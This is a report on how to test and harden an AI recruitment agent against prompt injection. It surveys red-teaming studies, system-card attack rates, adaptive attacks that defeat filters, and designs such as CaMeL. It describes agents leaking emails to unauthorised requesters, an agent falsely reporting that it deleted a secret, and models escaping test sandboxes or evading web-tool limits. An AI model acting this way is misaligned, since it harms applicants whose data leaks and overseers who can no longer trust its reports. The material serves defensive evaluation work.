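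Several attacks were simple requests. A researcher with no authority over an agent called Ash pretended to be in a hurry and requested a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the social security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the number, a bank account and medical details. An applicant could try the same two steps on a recruitment agent that answers questions by email, first asking for another applicant's address and then for "the thread about the payroll interviews". If the agent refused the first request but granted the second, a benchmark that tests only the first would record a success.

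Shapira and colleagues do not measure, or claim to measure, how often such failures happen. They reason that one counterexample is enough to prove a weakness, while proving robustness takes a great deal of evidence. Their agents had far more freedom than a commercial product should have, including unrestricted command lines and permission to rewrite their own instructions. The software was immature, and people prompted most of what the agents did. The researchers documented eleven cases in which the agents failed and five in which they resisted, for instance by refusing to help forge an email. A provider can use these cases as a list of things to try on its own agent.

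### What model companies publish

The recruitment agent's provider may hope to save effort by choosing a model with good results. Model companies publish these results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and Anthropic's are the most detailed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports from the card for Claude Opus 5 that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the security firm behind both contests, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, that model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

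TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which lists a low failure rate for attacks made directly through the chat and a higher one for attacks made through tools and outside content. An earlier comparison of four companies by the technology news site VentureBeat found that Meta had published results for its protective software instead of a model. On AgentDojo, two of Meta's filters together cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 1.75%.

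These numbers cannot be ranked, because each company picks its own attacks, setting and number of attempts, and some switch on safeguards that others leave off. Even figures for a single model vary widely, as the table shows for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model for which Gray Swan's work provides several measurements. The contest figures come from Dziemian and colleagues, and the rest from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

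| What the test counted | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| All attempts by contest participants, good and bad | 0.5% succeeded |
| Replay of 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5% succeeded |
| One very strong attack | 4.7% succeeded |
| Up to ten very strong attacks | 33.6% succeeded |
| Contest scenarios that somebody broke at least once | 35.1% |
| Up to 100 very strong attacks | 63% succeeded |

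A company that advertised the rate in the first row and a competitor that quoted the one in the last could both be truthful. Readers also cannot calculate one row from another. If each strong attack independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 more than 99% of the time. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios resist almost every attack while others fail after a few. For the recruitment agent, the number of attempts depends on the attacker. An applicant for one job normally submits one CV, but someone who sells doctored CVs could practise on the same product as often as they liked.

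The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A recruitment agent that clicks through a job portal would be closer to the graphical setting.

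The cards can still be used to compare successive models from the same company, provided the company has kept its test the same. They also show what level of risk a developer considers tolerable. Anthropic had already launched its browser extension when it wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". But a provider cannot learn from the cards whether its own agent, with its own tools and permissions, will email an applicant's file to a stranger.

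### Who decides whether an attack worked

For the simplest goals, ordinary code can check whether an attack succeeded. It looks in the outbox for a message with another applicant's data, or compares the scores in the database before and after the attack. Code gives the same result every time, but it detects only what its author wrote it to look for. If it checks only the outbox and the agent leaks the data inside a web address, the test wrongly records the attack as failed. Code can also mistakenly count a legitimate email to an applicant as theft because her name appears in somebody else's reference.

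Some goals require a judgment about text, such as whether the agent's reply hid the attack. Dziemian and colleagues used a second language model to score the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the reply passed if every score exceeded 7. They based this threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data. They sensibly withheld the attacker's text from the judging model, since hidden instructions in it might have influenced the scores. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass both the code check and the judging model's check.

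The second condition lowers the result considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these also passed the judging model, which gives the 8.5% in the ranking. The employer loses the file either way, so for data theft the provider should report the rate before the judging model is applied. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which a human's attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's task. Automated attacks in the same study had to achieve only the attacker's goal, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

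Human judges can correct a model's verdicts, but at extra expense. In the 2025 contest, AI systems gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to experts at the UK's AI Security Institute. But attackers appeal when they think they were wrongly denied a success, so appeals do little to catch successes that the AI judge wrongly granted. A provider could address this by having a person review random samples of the attacks judged successful and those judged unsuccessful.

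An agent's own account is the least reliable evidence of what it did. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its own mail software and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. If the recruitment agent reports that it ignored a suspicious CV, the tester still has to check the database to confirm that it did.

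Repeating a test can also change its result. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many of the attacks failed. They had judged each attack only once because the contest was so large. A provider with a few hundred test cases can run each one several times and report the share of runs in which the attack works.

### When a test reaches real systems

An agent being tested can act on anything its tools can reach. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during an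 evaluation that involved an outside firm's test environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents of this kind in 2026.

These evaluations asked models to hack, which a recruitment agent would not be asked to do. The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) are closer to office work. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the July incidents. A recruitment agent checking an accounting certificate during a test could easily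 do something similar on a professional body's website.

Newer models seem to overstep less. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, which is meant to limit what a program can reach, and gave models more than 1,800 tasks inside it, most of which they could solve only by leaving. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A second Anthropic test, called Siren, used routine tasks. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. The models made fewer attempts to overstep when told the rules explicitly. Even so, Anthropic's developer documentation states that a model's behaviour is not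 a security control, and advises restricting network access to the destinations an agent needs.

The provider should run its attacks in an isolated copy of the agent's environment, with the isolation enforced by the infrastructure. The copy should have no route to the internet, and its passwords should not work anywhere else. Recorded copies of web pages can stand in for the web. These restrictions make the test less realistic. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that attacks on coding agents succeeded less often because those scenarios came from real working sessions, which would mean that artificial scenarios distort the result. Models may also notice that a scenario is artificial. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and concedes that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

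Testing on the live system removes some of these doubts, but a successful attack would send a real applicant's file to the attacker. Partial isolation may not contain the consequences of a test. Shapira and colleagues kept their agents on separate virtual machines, but Ash had access to Moltbook, a public platform for AI agents. Ash published its version of the deleted email there, and another agent then put Ash on a public list of offenders for stealing credentials.

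A provider can get some of the benefit of a live test with little of the danger. After the sealed tests, it can install the agent in the employer's actual software, open an invented vacancy and have its testers apply under invented names. The email tool should be able to reach only the testers' mailboxes, and the database account should be able to access only the invented applicants' records. This would reveal, for instance, that the employer's document reader extracts hidden text that the reader in the sealed copy ignored. The provider still has to test attacks through outside services in the sealed copy, because the firm that checks accounting certificates has not agreed to let anyone tamper with its tool descriptions.

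## How much does a passed test prove?

Suppose the tester gives the recruitment agent 300 doctored CVs, one per search, and none of them changes a score or triggers an email. This result supports the claim that attacks like those 300 rarely work, but not the broader claim the provider would like to put in its technical file, that the agent resists hidden instructions. The tester can estimate statistically how often such attacks succeed, but not how closely next year's attacks will resemble the 300 CVs. When researchers let attackers adapt to the agent under test, many good results turned into bad ones.

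### What 300 failed attacks show

Let p be the true success rate, the share of attacks that would work in an unlimited number of attempts of the same kind. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the odds of the next, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. With a true rate of 1% and 300 attempts, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make 300 failures in a row even less likely, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%. When no attack succeeds, 3/n is a good approximation of this limit, and here it gives 3/300 = 1%.

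The true rate may be far below 1%, or even zero, but the provider cannot claim so on this evidence. It should therefore work out what a 1% rate would mean in use. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For an employer that receives 50 hostile CVs a year, that is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. For a single attacker who gets 100 tries, it is 63%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model. At 1% per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

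| Independent attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in 50 attempts at that rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 39% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |

Even a test in which some attacks succeed leaves a range of possible true rates. In the earlier example, hidden text raised the attacker's score in 14 of 2,000 searches, or 0.7%, and the provider's limit was 1%. *Wilson's interval*, a standard formula that *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses for attack success, gives the range. The ends of the range are the two values of p that solve (p̂ − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n, where p̂ is the measured rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the range is 0.4% to 1.2%, so although the agent passed the test, its true rate may still be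 above the limit.

These figures also assume that the tester notices every success. If her check catches only 60% of data thefts, 300 clean results put the upper limit at about 1.7% instead of 1%. False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the measured rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that two systems with the same true rate of 50% can score 46% and 60%, even if the judge is right 80% of the time on both, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

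### Why real attacks are not independent or typical

A tester might reach 300 attempts by running 30 different hidden texts ten times each. If each text either always works or never does, she has only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit on a new text's chance of working is about 10%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, makes the related point that the formula for many tries describes what an attacker can achieve only if the tries differ, because either the text or the target's responses vary.

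An average success rate can hide large differences between attacks. A rate of 1% could mean that every doctored CV has a 1% chance, or that one hidden text in a hundred works every time and can be reused or sold by whoever finds it. The results of the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues were closer to the second case. Participants succeeded in 0.5% to 1.3% of attempts against the three Claude models, but when the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If 50 applicants bought a hidden text that works half the time, about 25 would get a false score, whereas a 1% average would predict one false score for every 100 applicants.

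The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tested five attacks on an agent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average when each was tried once. With 25 tries per attack, the average chance of succeeding at least once rose to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on each independent try, that figure would have been almost 100%, so some attacks evidently worked almost at once and others hardly ever.

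Attackers also learn from their successes. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack Gemini 3.8 Flash in 100 scenarios. When the attacking agents started with no known strategies and could not carry lessons from one scenario to the next, the model withstood 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios. When they could save each successful strategy and use it in later scenarios, that share fell to 5%.

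An attacker can also practise on a different agent from the one he intends to attack. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their collection that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, and reran them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. A job applicant could try hundreds of hidden texts on another company's model and submit one CV containing the best of them, so the employer would see only one attempt.

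### How adaptive attacks change the results

Security researchers therefore prefer adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the defended agent until they work or the budget runs out. CAISI tested an agent built on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. Working with the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on tasks it had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking settings, which they weren't designed for.

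*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, extended this approach to 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For the defences tested on AgentDojo, an attack-writing program saw the agent's responses and had up to 800 attempts per scenario. *AutoDojo* used a much weaker attacker, which learned only whether an attack text had worked and had six rounds of revision.

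The table gives some of the results. Spotlighting marks the source of each passage so that the model can tell the user's words from outside text. PIGuard and DataFilter look for planted instructions in what the agent reads. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times. DRIFT restricts the agent to a plan derived from the user's request.

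| Study | Defence | Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None added | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% | One red-teaming exercise |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | Median of 14 attempts |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | Median of 20 attempts |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | Median of 46 attempts |
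| *The Attacker Moves Second* | PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | Median of 82 attempts |
| *AutoDojo* | PIGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28% | Six rounds |
| *AutoDojo* | DataFilter | GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 33% | Six rounds |
| *AutoDojo* | DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | 3% | 6% | Six rounds |

The medians count only scenarios that the attacker eventually broke. Part of the jump in *The Attacker Moves Second* also comes from the number of tries, since one success in up to 800 attempts counted as breaking a scenario, while the fixed attack was a single template. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise this kind of comparison in jailbreak research. Their objection is weaker here because half of the successful searches against Spotlighting took 14 attempts or fewer. It does not apply to CAISI's result, which comes from new attacks on fresh tasks.

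An attacker who knows how the defence works does better still. Against MELON on Meta's Llama 3.3, the program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without that knowledge and in 95% with it. It found a text that told the agent to ignore the planted instructions if its task was to summarise, so MELON's second run showed no sign of the attack. On 29 scenarios that both the program and people attempted, the program broke 69%. The people, who were competing for $20,000 in prizes, together broke all 29, though up to 500 of them had tried.

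Newer models resist attacks better, but the attackers have improved too. Kurakin and colleagues say that recent Gemini models fall for fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Dziemian and colleagues' contest. In their own test, 16 cooperating agents had up to 320 attempts per scenario to make the target model call an unrelated tool. When the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, they succeeded against Argon itself in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. In the same comparison, Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario when the agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, so a provider that used only those attackers and stopped at 150 attempts would have recorded no successful attacks.

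Google's researchers tested the model without the defences that normally surround it, so a finished product should do better. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. The main test also used harmless planted goals, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor, so that a model could not pass merely by recognising harm. This makes the test harsher than one about data theft, but fairly realistic for applicant 87, because writing a score of 96 to the database is also an ordinary, harmless-looking tool call.

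### Leaked attacks, recognised tests and changed settings

A model may pass a test because its developer trained it on the same attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks that had worked on its own models, so that the companies could improve them. This is sensible, but a later model's good result on those attacks may show only that it has learned them. Such learning can give little protection against other attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that about 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, while 96% of adaptive attacks did. A provider can reduce the problem by writing new attacks for each assessment and keeping them from the people who train or configure the agent.

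The agent may also recognise that it is being tested, as the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both acknowledged about their own tests. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, which would make the measured rate too low. But it can also behave worse, because a model that believes nothing is real may see no harm in following an instruction. That may explain why the simulation template worked so widely in Dziemian and colleagues' contest.

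A tester can compare runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. However, model companies usually don't show customers the full reasoning, and a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them. Using varied, realistic material is a better precaution, because if one program generates all 140 CVs, their similar phrasing may reveal the test before the agent reaches the doctored one.

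Results also depend on the exact model and its settings. With Argon as the attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 3% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 31% and 3.8 Flash in 34%. Argon itself withstood them in 87%. A provider that tested its agent on Argon and then switched to a cheaper Flash model would have to discard the result. Dziemian and colleagues found a smaller difference between settings for Kimi K2, which fell for 35% of replayed attacks when it answered directly and 30% when it reasoned first.

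Some settings matter only when an attacker tries repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, on two older Llama models. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature, because more requests gained a small chance of success. A provider that tested each CV only once would not detect this increase.

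### Three ways to set a threshold

Article 9 requires the provider to set its thresholds before testing, but the draft cybersecurity standard may not specify them. The provider could limit the rate of successful attacks, require the agent to withstand an attacker with a given budget, or limit the expected harm.

The simplest standard is a maximum rate, such as the 1% limit on changed scores. Anyone can check the count, and the rate is useful for comparing versions of an agent if the attacks stay the same. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes a similar case for comparing models, because it reports large differences between them that general ability did not fully explain. The limit should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval, so 14 successes in 2,000 would fail even though the observed rate is 0.7%.

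The main objection is that an attack success rate can't be interpreted without knowing which attacks produced it. In the contest that accompanied *The Attacker Moves Second*, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard protected it. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who submitted and how much they had practised. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to define the kinds of attack they are sampling, what counts as success and how they combine repeated tries. A provider can also pass by repeating the test until it gets a lucky result. An agent with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of resisting all 300 attempts in a test, but if the provider runs the test 20 times, it has a 63% chance of at least one result with no successful attacks, which it could then file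 alone. The technical file should therefore include every test.

A budget of attempts accounts for an attacker's persistence. The provider might require that no attacker get the agent to email an applicant's file within 320 adaptive attempts. Kurakin and colleagues report their results similarly, as the share of scenarios that withstand a given number of attempts. This suits the recruitment agent because the provider can match the budget to the threat, testing with a few attempts for an ordinary applicant and hundreds for someone who sells doctored CVs.

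The number of attempts is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns against comparing people and programs by the number of tries before the first success, because programs make far more tries at little cost. Argon's result also shows that 150 attempts by a strong model are a different test from 150 by a weak one, so the threshold has to specify the attacker and what it knows about the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* rejects limited budgets on principle, arguing that a defence is not secure if it fails after a day of attacks run on rented computers. That is the right standard for judging a defence, but Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and the cost of an attack affects that risk.

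*Cortex* counts a whole adaptive search as one trial, so allowing more attempts per scenario does not increase the number of trials. If the agent withstands 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, the provider has 100 clean trials, not 32,000, and the upper limit on the share of scenarios an attacker could break is about 3%.

Expected harm is the number of attempts times their chance of success times the damage each success does, added up over all types of attack. This measure fits the law best because the law is concerned with risk. An average success rate leaves out how much damage each attack does. CAISI's average of 57% covered five attacks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom. The theft of large amounts of data seldom succeeded, but CAISI still thinks it needs attention because the damage would be so great.

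Suppose 40 of the 50 hostile CVs the recruitment agent receives each year aim for a better score and 10 aim to steal data. With the upper limit of 1.2% for score changes, the employer should expect at most about 0.5 false scores a year. No theft succeeded in 2,000 searches, so the upper limit for theft is 0.15%. With ten attempts a year and 139 files at stake in each, the employer should expect at most about two leaked files a year. If the agent could open only one applicant's file at a time, that limit would drop to about 0.015. A threshold based only on the success rate would not reflect this improvement.

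The estimate depends on how many applicants hide instructions, which nobody knows, and a provider that wants to pass can assume few. If an adaptive attacker succeeds half the time, the same ten attempts leak about 700 files instead of two. The average is also about the same whether two files leak every year or 139 leak once every 70 years, although the people affected and the regulator might see these cases very differently. The provider still has to decide how many false scores are as bad as one leaked file.

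The three methods work best together. The provider can use expected harm to decide which outcomes need the strictest limits, set a budget for those outcomes, and use a rate to check that a new version is no worse than the last. For data theft, it might require that the agent withstand 320 attempts in each of 300 scenarios by a named attacking model that knows how the filters work. If the agent never failed, the test would support an upper limit of 1% on the share of scenarios in which that attacker succeeds within 320 attempts, but the result might not hold against a stronger model released the next month. The test would also take up to 96,000 runs of the agent, which a small software firm may not be able to afford.

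## Can an agent's design give stronger evidence than testing?

An agent without an email tool cannot email an applicant's file to a stranger, whatever instructions a CV contains. The provider can prove this by listing the agent's tools, and the proof will still hold against cleverer attacks next year. Researchers have built agents on this principle, with ordinary software around the model to rule out the worst actions. These designs stop almost every attack meant to make an agent do something new, though the agents usually complete fewer tasks. They do much less to keep a ranking fair, because hidden text can raise a score without making the agent do anything unusual.

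### Limits outside the model

The recruitment agent is instructed to leave rejections to a recruiter. Nannini and colleagues argue that such an instruction is not a security control, because the model might not follow it. They read Article 15 as requiring the interface between the model and its tools to enforce the limit by not offering the forbidden action. An agent that summarises email, for example, needs a connection that can read the inbox but cannot send or delete messages. Likewise, the recruitment agent's database account could lack permission to mark candidates as rejected.

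Least privilege is the rule that a program holds only the permissions its current task needs. Nannini and colleagues want providers to apply it to each action. The agent would receive a credential just before it needs one, would never have more rights than the person it works for, and would lose rights while it handles text from strangers. In the payroll search, the harness could keep the email tool locked until the last CV has left the model's input. Nannini and colleagues base their case on legal reasoning and published attacks, and do not measure how many attacks least privilege would stop.

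Ordinary access control also usually ignores what an agent has done before, as Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. An agent that may read records and send email can use those same two permissions to steal data or to carry out an honest search. This is why a confused deputy is hard to catch, and an employer who removed either permission would make the agent much less useful.

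### Separating the reader from the actor

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Of its six designs, map-reduce suits CVs well. A separate model call with no tools reads each CV and may return only a number, and ordinary code checks that it is a number and sorts the results. Applicant 87's hidden text then reaches a model that cannot send email or see the other applicants, though he can still raise his score. The recruiter also loses the two lines of reasons, unless the harness shows them to her without passing them to a model that has tools.

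CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, handles more varied tasks with two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and does not pass those values to the planning model. For the payroll search, the program would open each CV, get a score from the reading model, save it, sort the scores and invite the top five. Text hidden in a CV can change a value but cannot add a step, because the planning model finished the program before any CV was opened. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

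A fixed list of steps does not protect the contents of each step. If the program asks the reading model to write a personal note for each invitation, hidden text could influence the note. CaMeL therefore tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a successor, explains that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks the tags against the provider's rules before each tool call.

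The tags combine so that only people who may read every source may read a text derived from those sources. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out this rule for similar designs at Microsoft. Suppose only the recruiter and the applicant concerned may read each file. Only the recruiter may then read notes drawn from the files of applicants 12 and 87, because {recruiter, applicant 12} ∩ {recruiter, applicant 87} = {recruiter}. The email tool would block an email containing those notes to applicant 87, even though his address is in the applicant database.

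### Attacks stopped and work lost

Reports differ on how much this family of designs reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance, while Kolluri and colleagues found that such designs lose up to 30% of task completion on the same benchmark. The most recent measurements are in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, who split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. They measured the loss in task performance on a second benchmark, which covers industrial equipment maintenance.

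| Study | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, average of five models | 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, 0.0% with their multi-agent version | 21.6 points fewer with CaMeL, and another 3.2 fewer with the multi-agent version |
| Kolluri and colleagues, browser tasks, four models | 14.6% to 61.1% without the design, none with it | 25.0% to 72.9% without the design, 50.0% to 85.4% with it |

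The averages in the first row hide large differences between models. The two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points with CaMeL. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, so on this benchmark a provider using GPT-5.5 would accept that loss for no gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero does not show immunity, since stronger adaptive attacks might still work. Their own zero is better evidence because the design gives a reason why cleverer wording should not help, while the count alone would only put the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.4% per model.

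The second row makes the design look better than it is, because the browser tasks were commenting on a post or upvoting it. The agent never had to read the hostile text to decide what to do, whereas a recruitment agent has to read every CV.

Most of the lost work comes from CaMeL agents having to plan in advance. If a CV lists an unknown accounting certificate, an ordinary agent can decide to search for the issuing body, while a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already contains that branch. The problem is worse for agents that operate a screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that these agents needed programs with about 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It is also hard to write data rules for clicks, because the same click might log in or delete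 a record. A provider that wants this kind of evidence should therefore give its agent narrow tools instead of letting it click through a job portal.

### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee for one agent does not carry over to a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of all the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both treated the planted text as data and kept to their programs. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which took the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent therefore followed the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that,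 under mild assumptions, any such group can fail in this way if one of its tools returns untrusted text.

The proposed remedy gives each request two separate fields, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It works for agents arranged in a tree, where each agent reports to one superior. The interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies, a weakness it inherits from CaMeL. The proof therefore applies more fully to the design than to the software.

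All of these designs trust some of their parts. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are honest, and exclude attacks through tool descriptions. If the operator of the certificate-checking service added a hostile sentence to the service's description, the planning model would treat it as trusted text.

Foerster and colleagues describe a different gap, which they call branch steering, in which an attacker who cannot add steps to a program can still influence which of its branches runs. In their example, a fake cookie notice gets the agent to click an advertisement, because the program already included a step for closing cookie notices. The payroll program contains a branch that invites anyone in the top five. Hidden text that raises applicant 87's score into the top five gets him invited, using only steps that the planning model wrote. Peters-Gill and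 colleagues do not count this as a violation of control-flow integrity.

### Rules over the whole sequence

Kaptein and colleagues propose checking each action against everything the agent has done so far. Reading a record is harmless and so is sending an email, but reading a record and then emailing an outsider may be theft. Each rule is a function π(A, P, s*, Σ) that estimates the probability of a violation, where A is the agent, P the steps it has taken, s* the step it proposes and Σ a record shared by all of the organisation's agents. Ordinary permissions are the special case in which the rule depends only on the agent and the type of action. Software outside the agent combines the rules' estimates into v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)… and then allows, pauses or blocks the step.

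When the agent tries to send something outside, one of their rules divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has touched by the maximum on the scale. If applicant files rate 4 out of 5, any email sent after reading one scores 0.8. This is a poor fit for hiring, because the agent has read 140 files before it sends the first invitation, and an honest invitation scores the same as an email that steals data. A better rule has to take into account what the email contains, which CaMeL's tags would show. The combination formula can also cause trouble, since ten rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, which might block a step that no single rule would block.

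Kaptein and colleagues' proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments. Their reference system comes from a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with, and it treats the scores as measures of severity because nobody has yet checked them against real violations. They also warn that an agent that can write and run code might bypass the checks. Still, the checks always give the same result for the same inputs, so an assessor can replay a decision, which she cannot do with a model's answer.

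### What an assessor can check by inspection

If ordinary software decides whether something can happen, an assessor can read the code and settings and try the forbidden action directly, without going through the model. If a model or a person decides, the assessor needs measurements of how often it happens.

The ban on sending applicants' files outside belongs in the first group if the provider closes every route. The email tool could accept only an applicant's number and an interview time, insert them into a fixed text, and take the address from the application form. The calendar tool needs the same restrictions because calendar invitations carry free text. Web searches are harder to restrict because a web address can contain data. The provider could remove general browsing and let the agent send the certificate service only a certificate number, in a format that ordinary code checks. An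 assessor then learns more from one refused attempt per rule than from 300 failed attacks on a model, though she still has to look for a route that everyone forgot.

| Claim about the recruitment agent | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It cannot read other vacancies' records | Inspect the database permissions |
| It cannot email an applicant's file | Inspect every tool that sends data out |
| One CV cannot change another applicant's score | Inspect that a separate call reads each CV and returns only a number |
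| No invitation leaves without a recorded approval | Inspect the software that holds the email |
| Hidden text rarely raises an applicant's own score | Measure with adaptive attacks |
| The recruiter notices a manipulated ranking | Measure with recruiters |
| The agent still completes its searches | Measure on ordinary tasks |

No permission rule can protect the score itself, because writing scores is the agent's job. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injected text in about 1% of 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software firm. More than 90% of these injections contained no instructions, only concealed skill lists or made-up experience meant for the software to count. A design that perfectly separates instructions from data would still score a hidden skill list, because it would treat the list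 as data.

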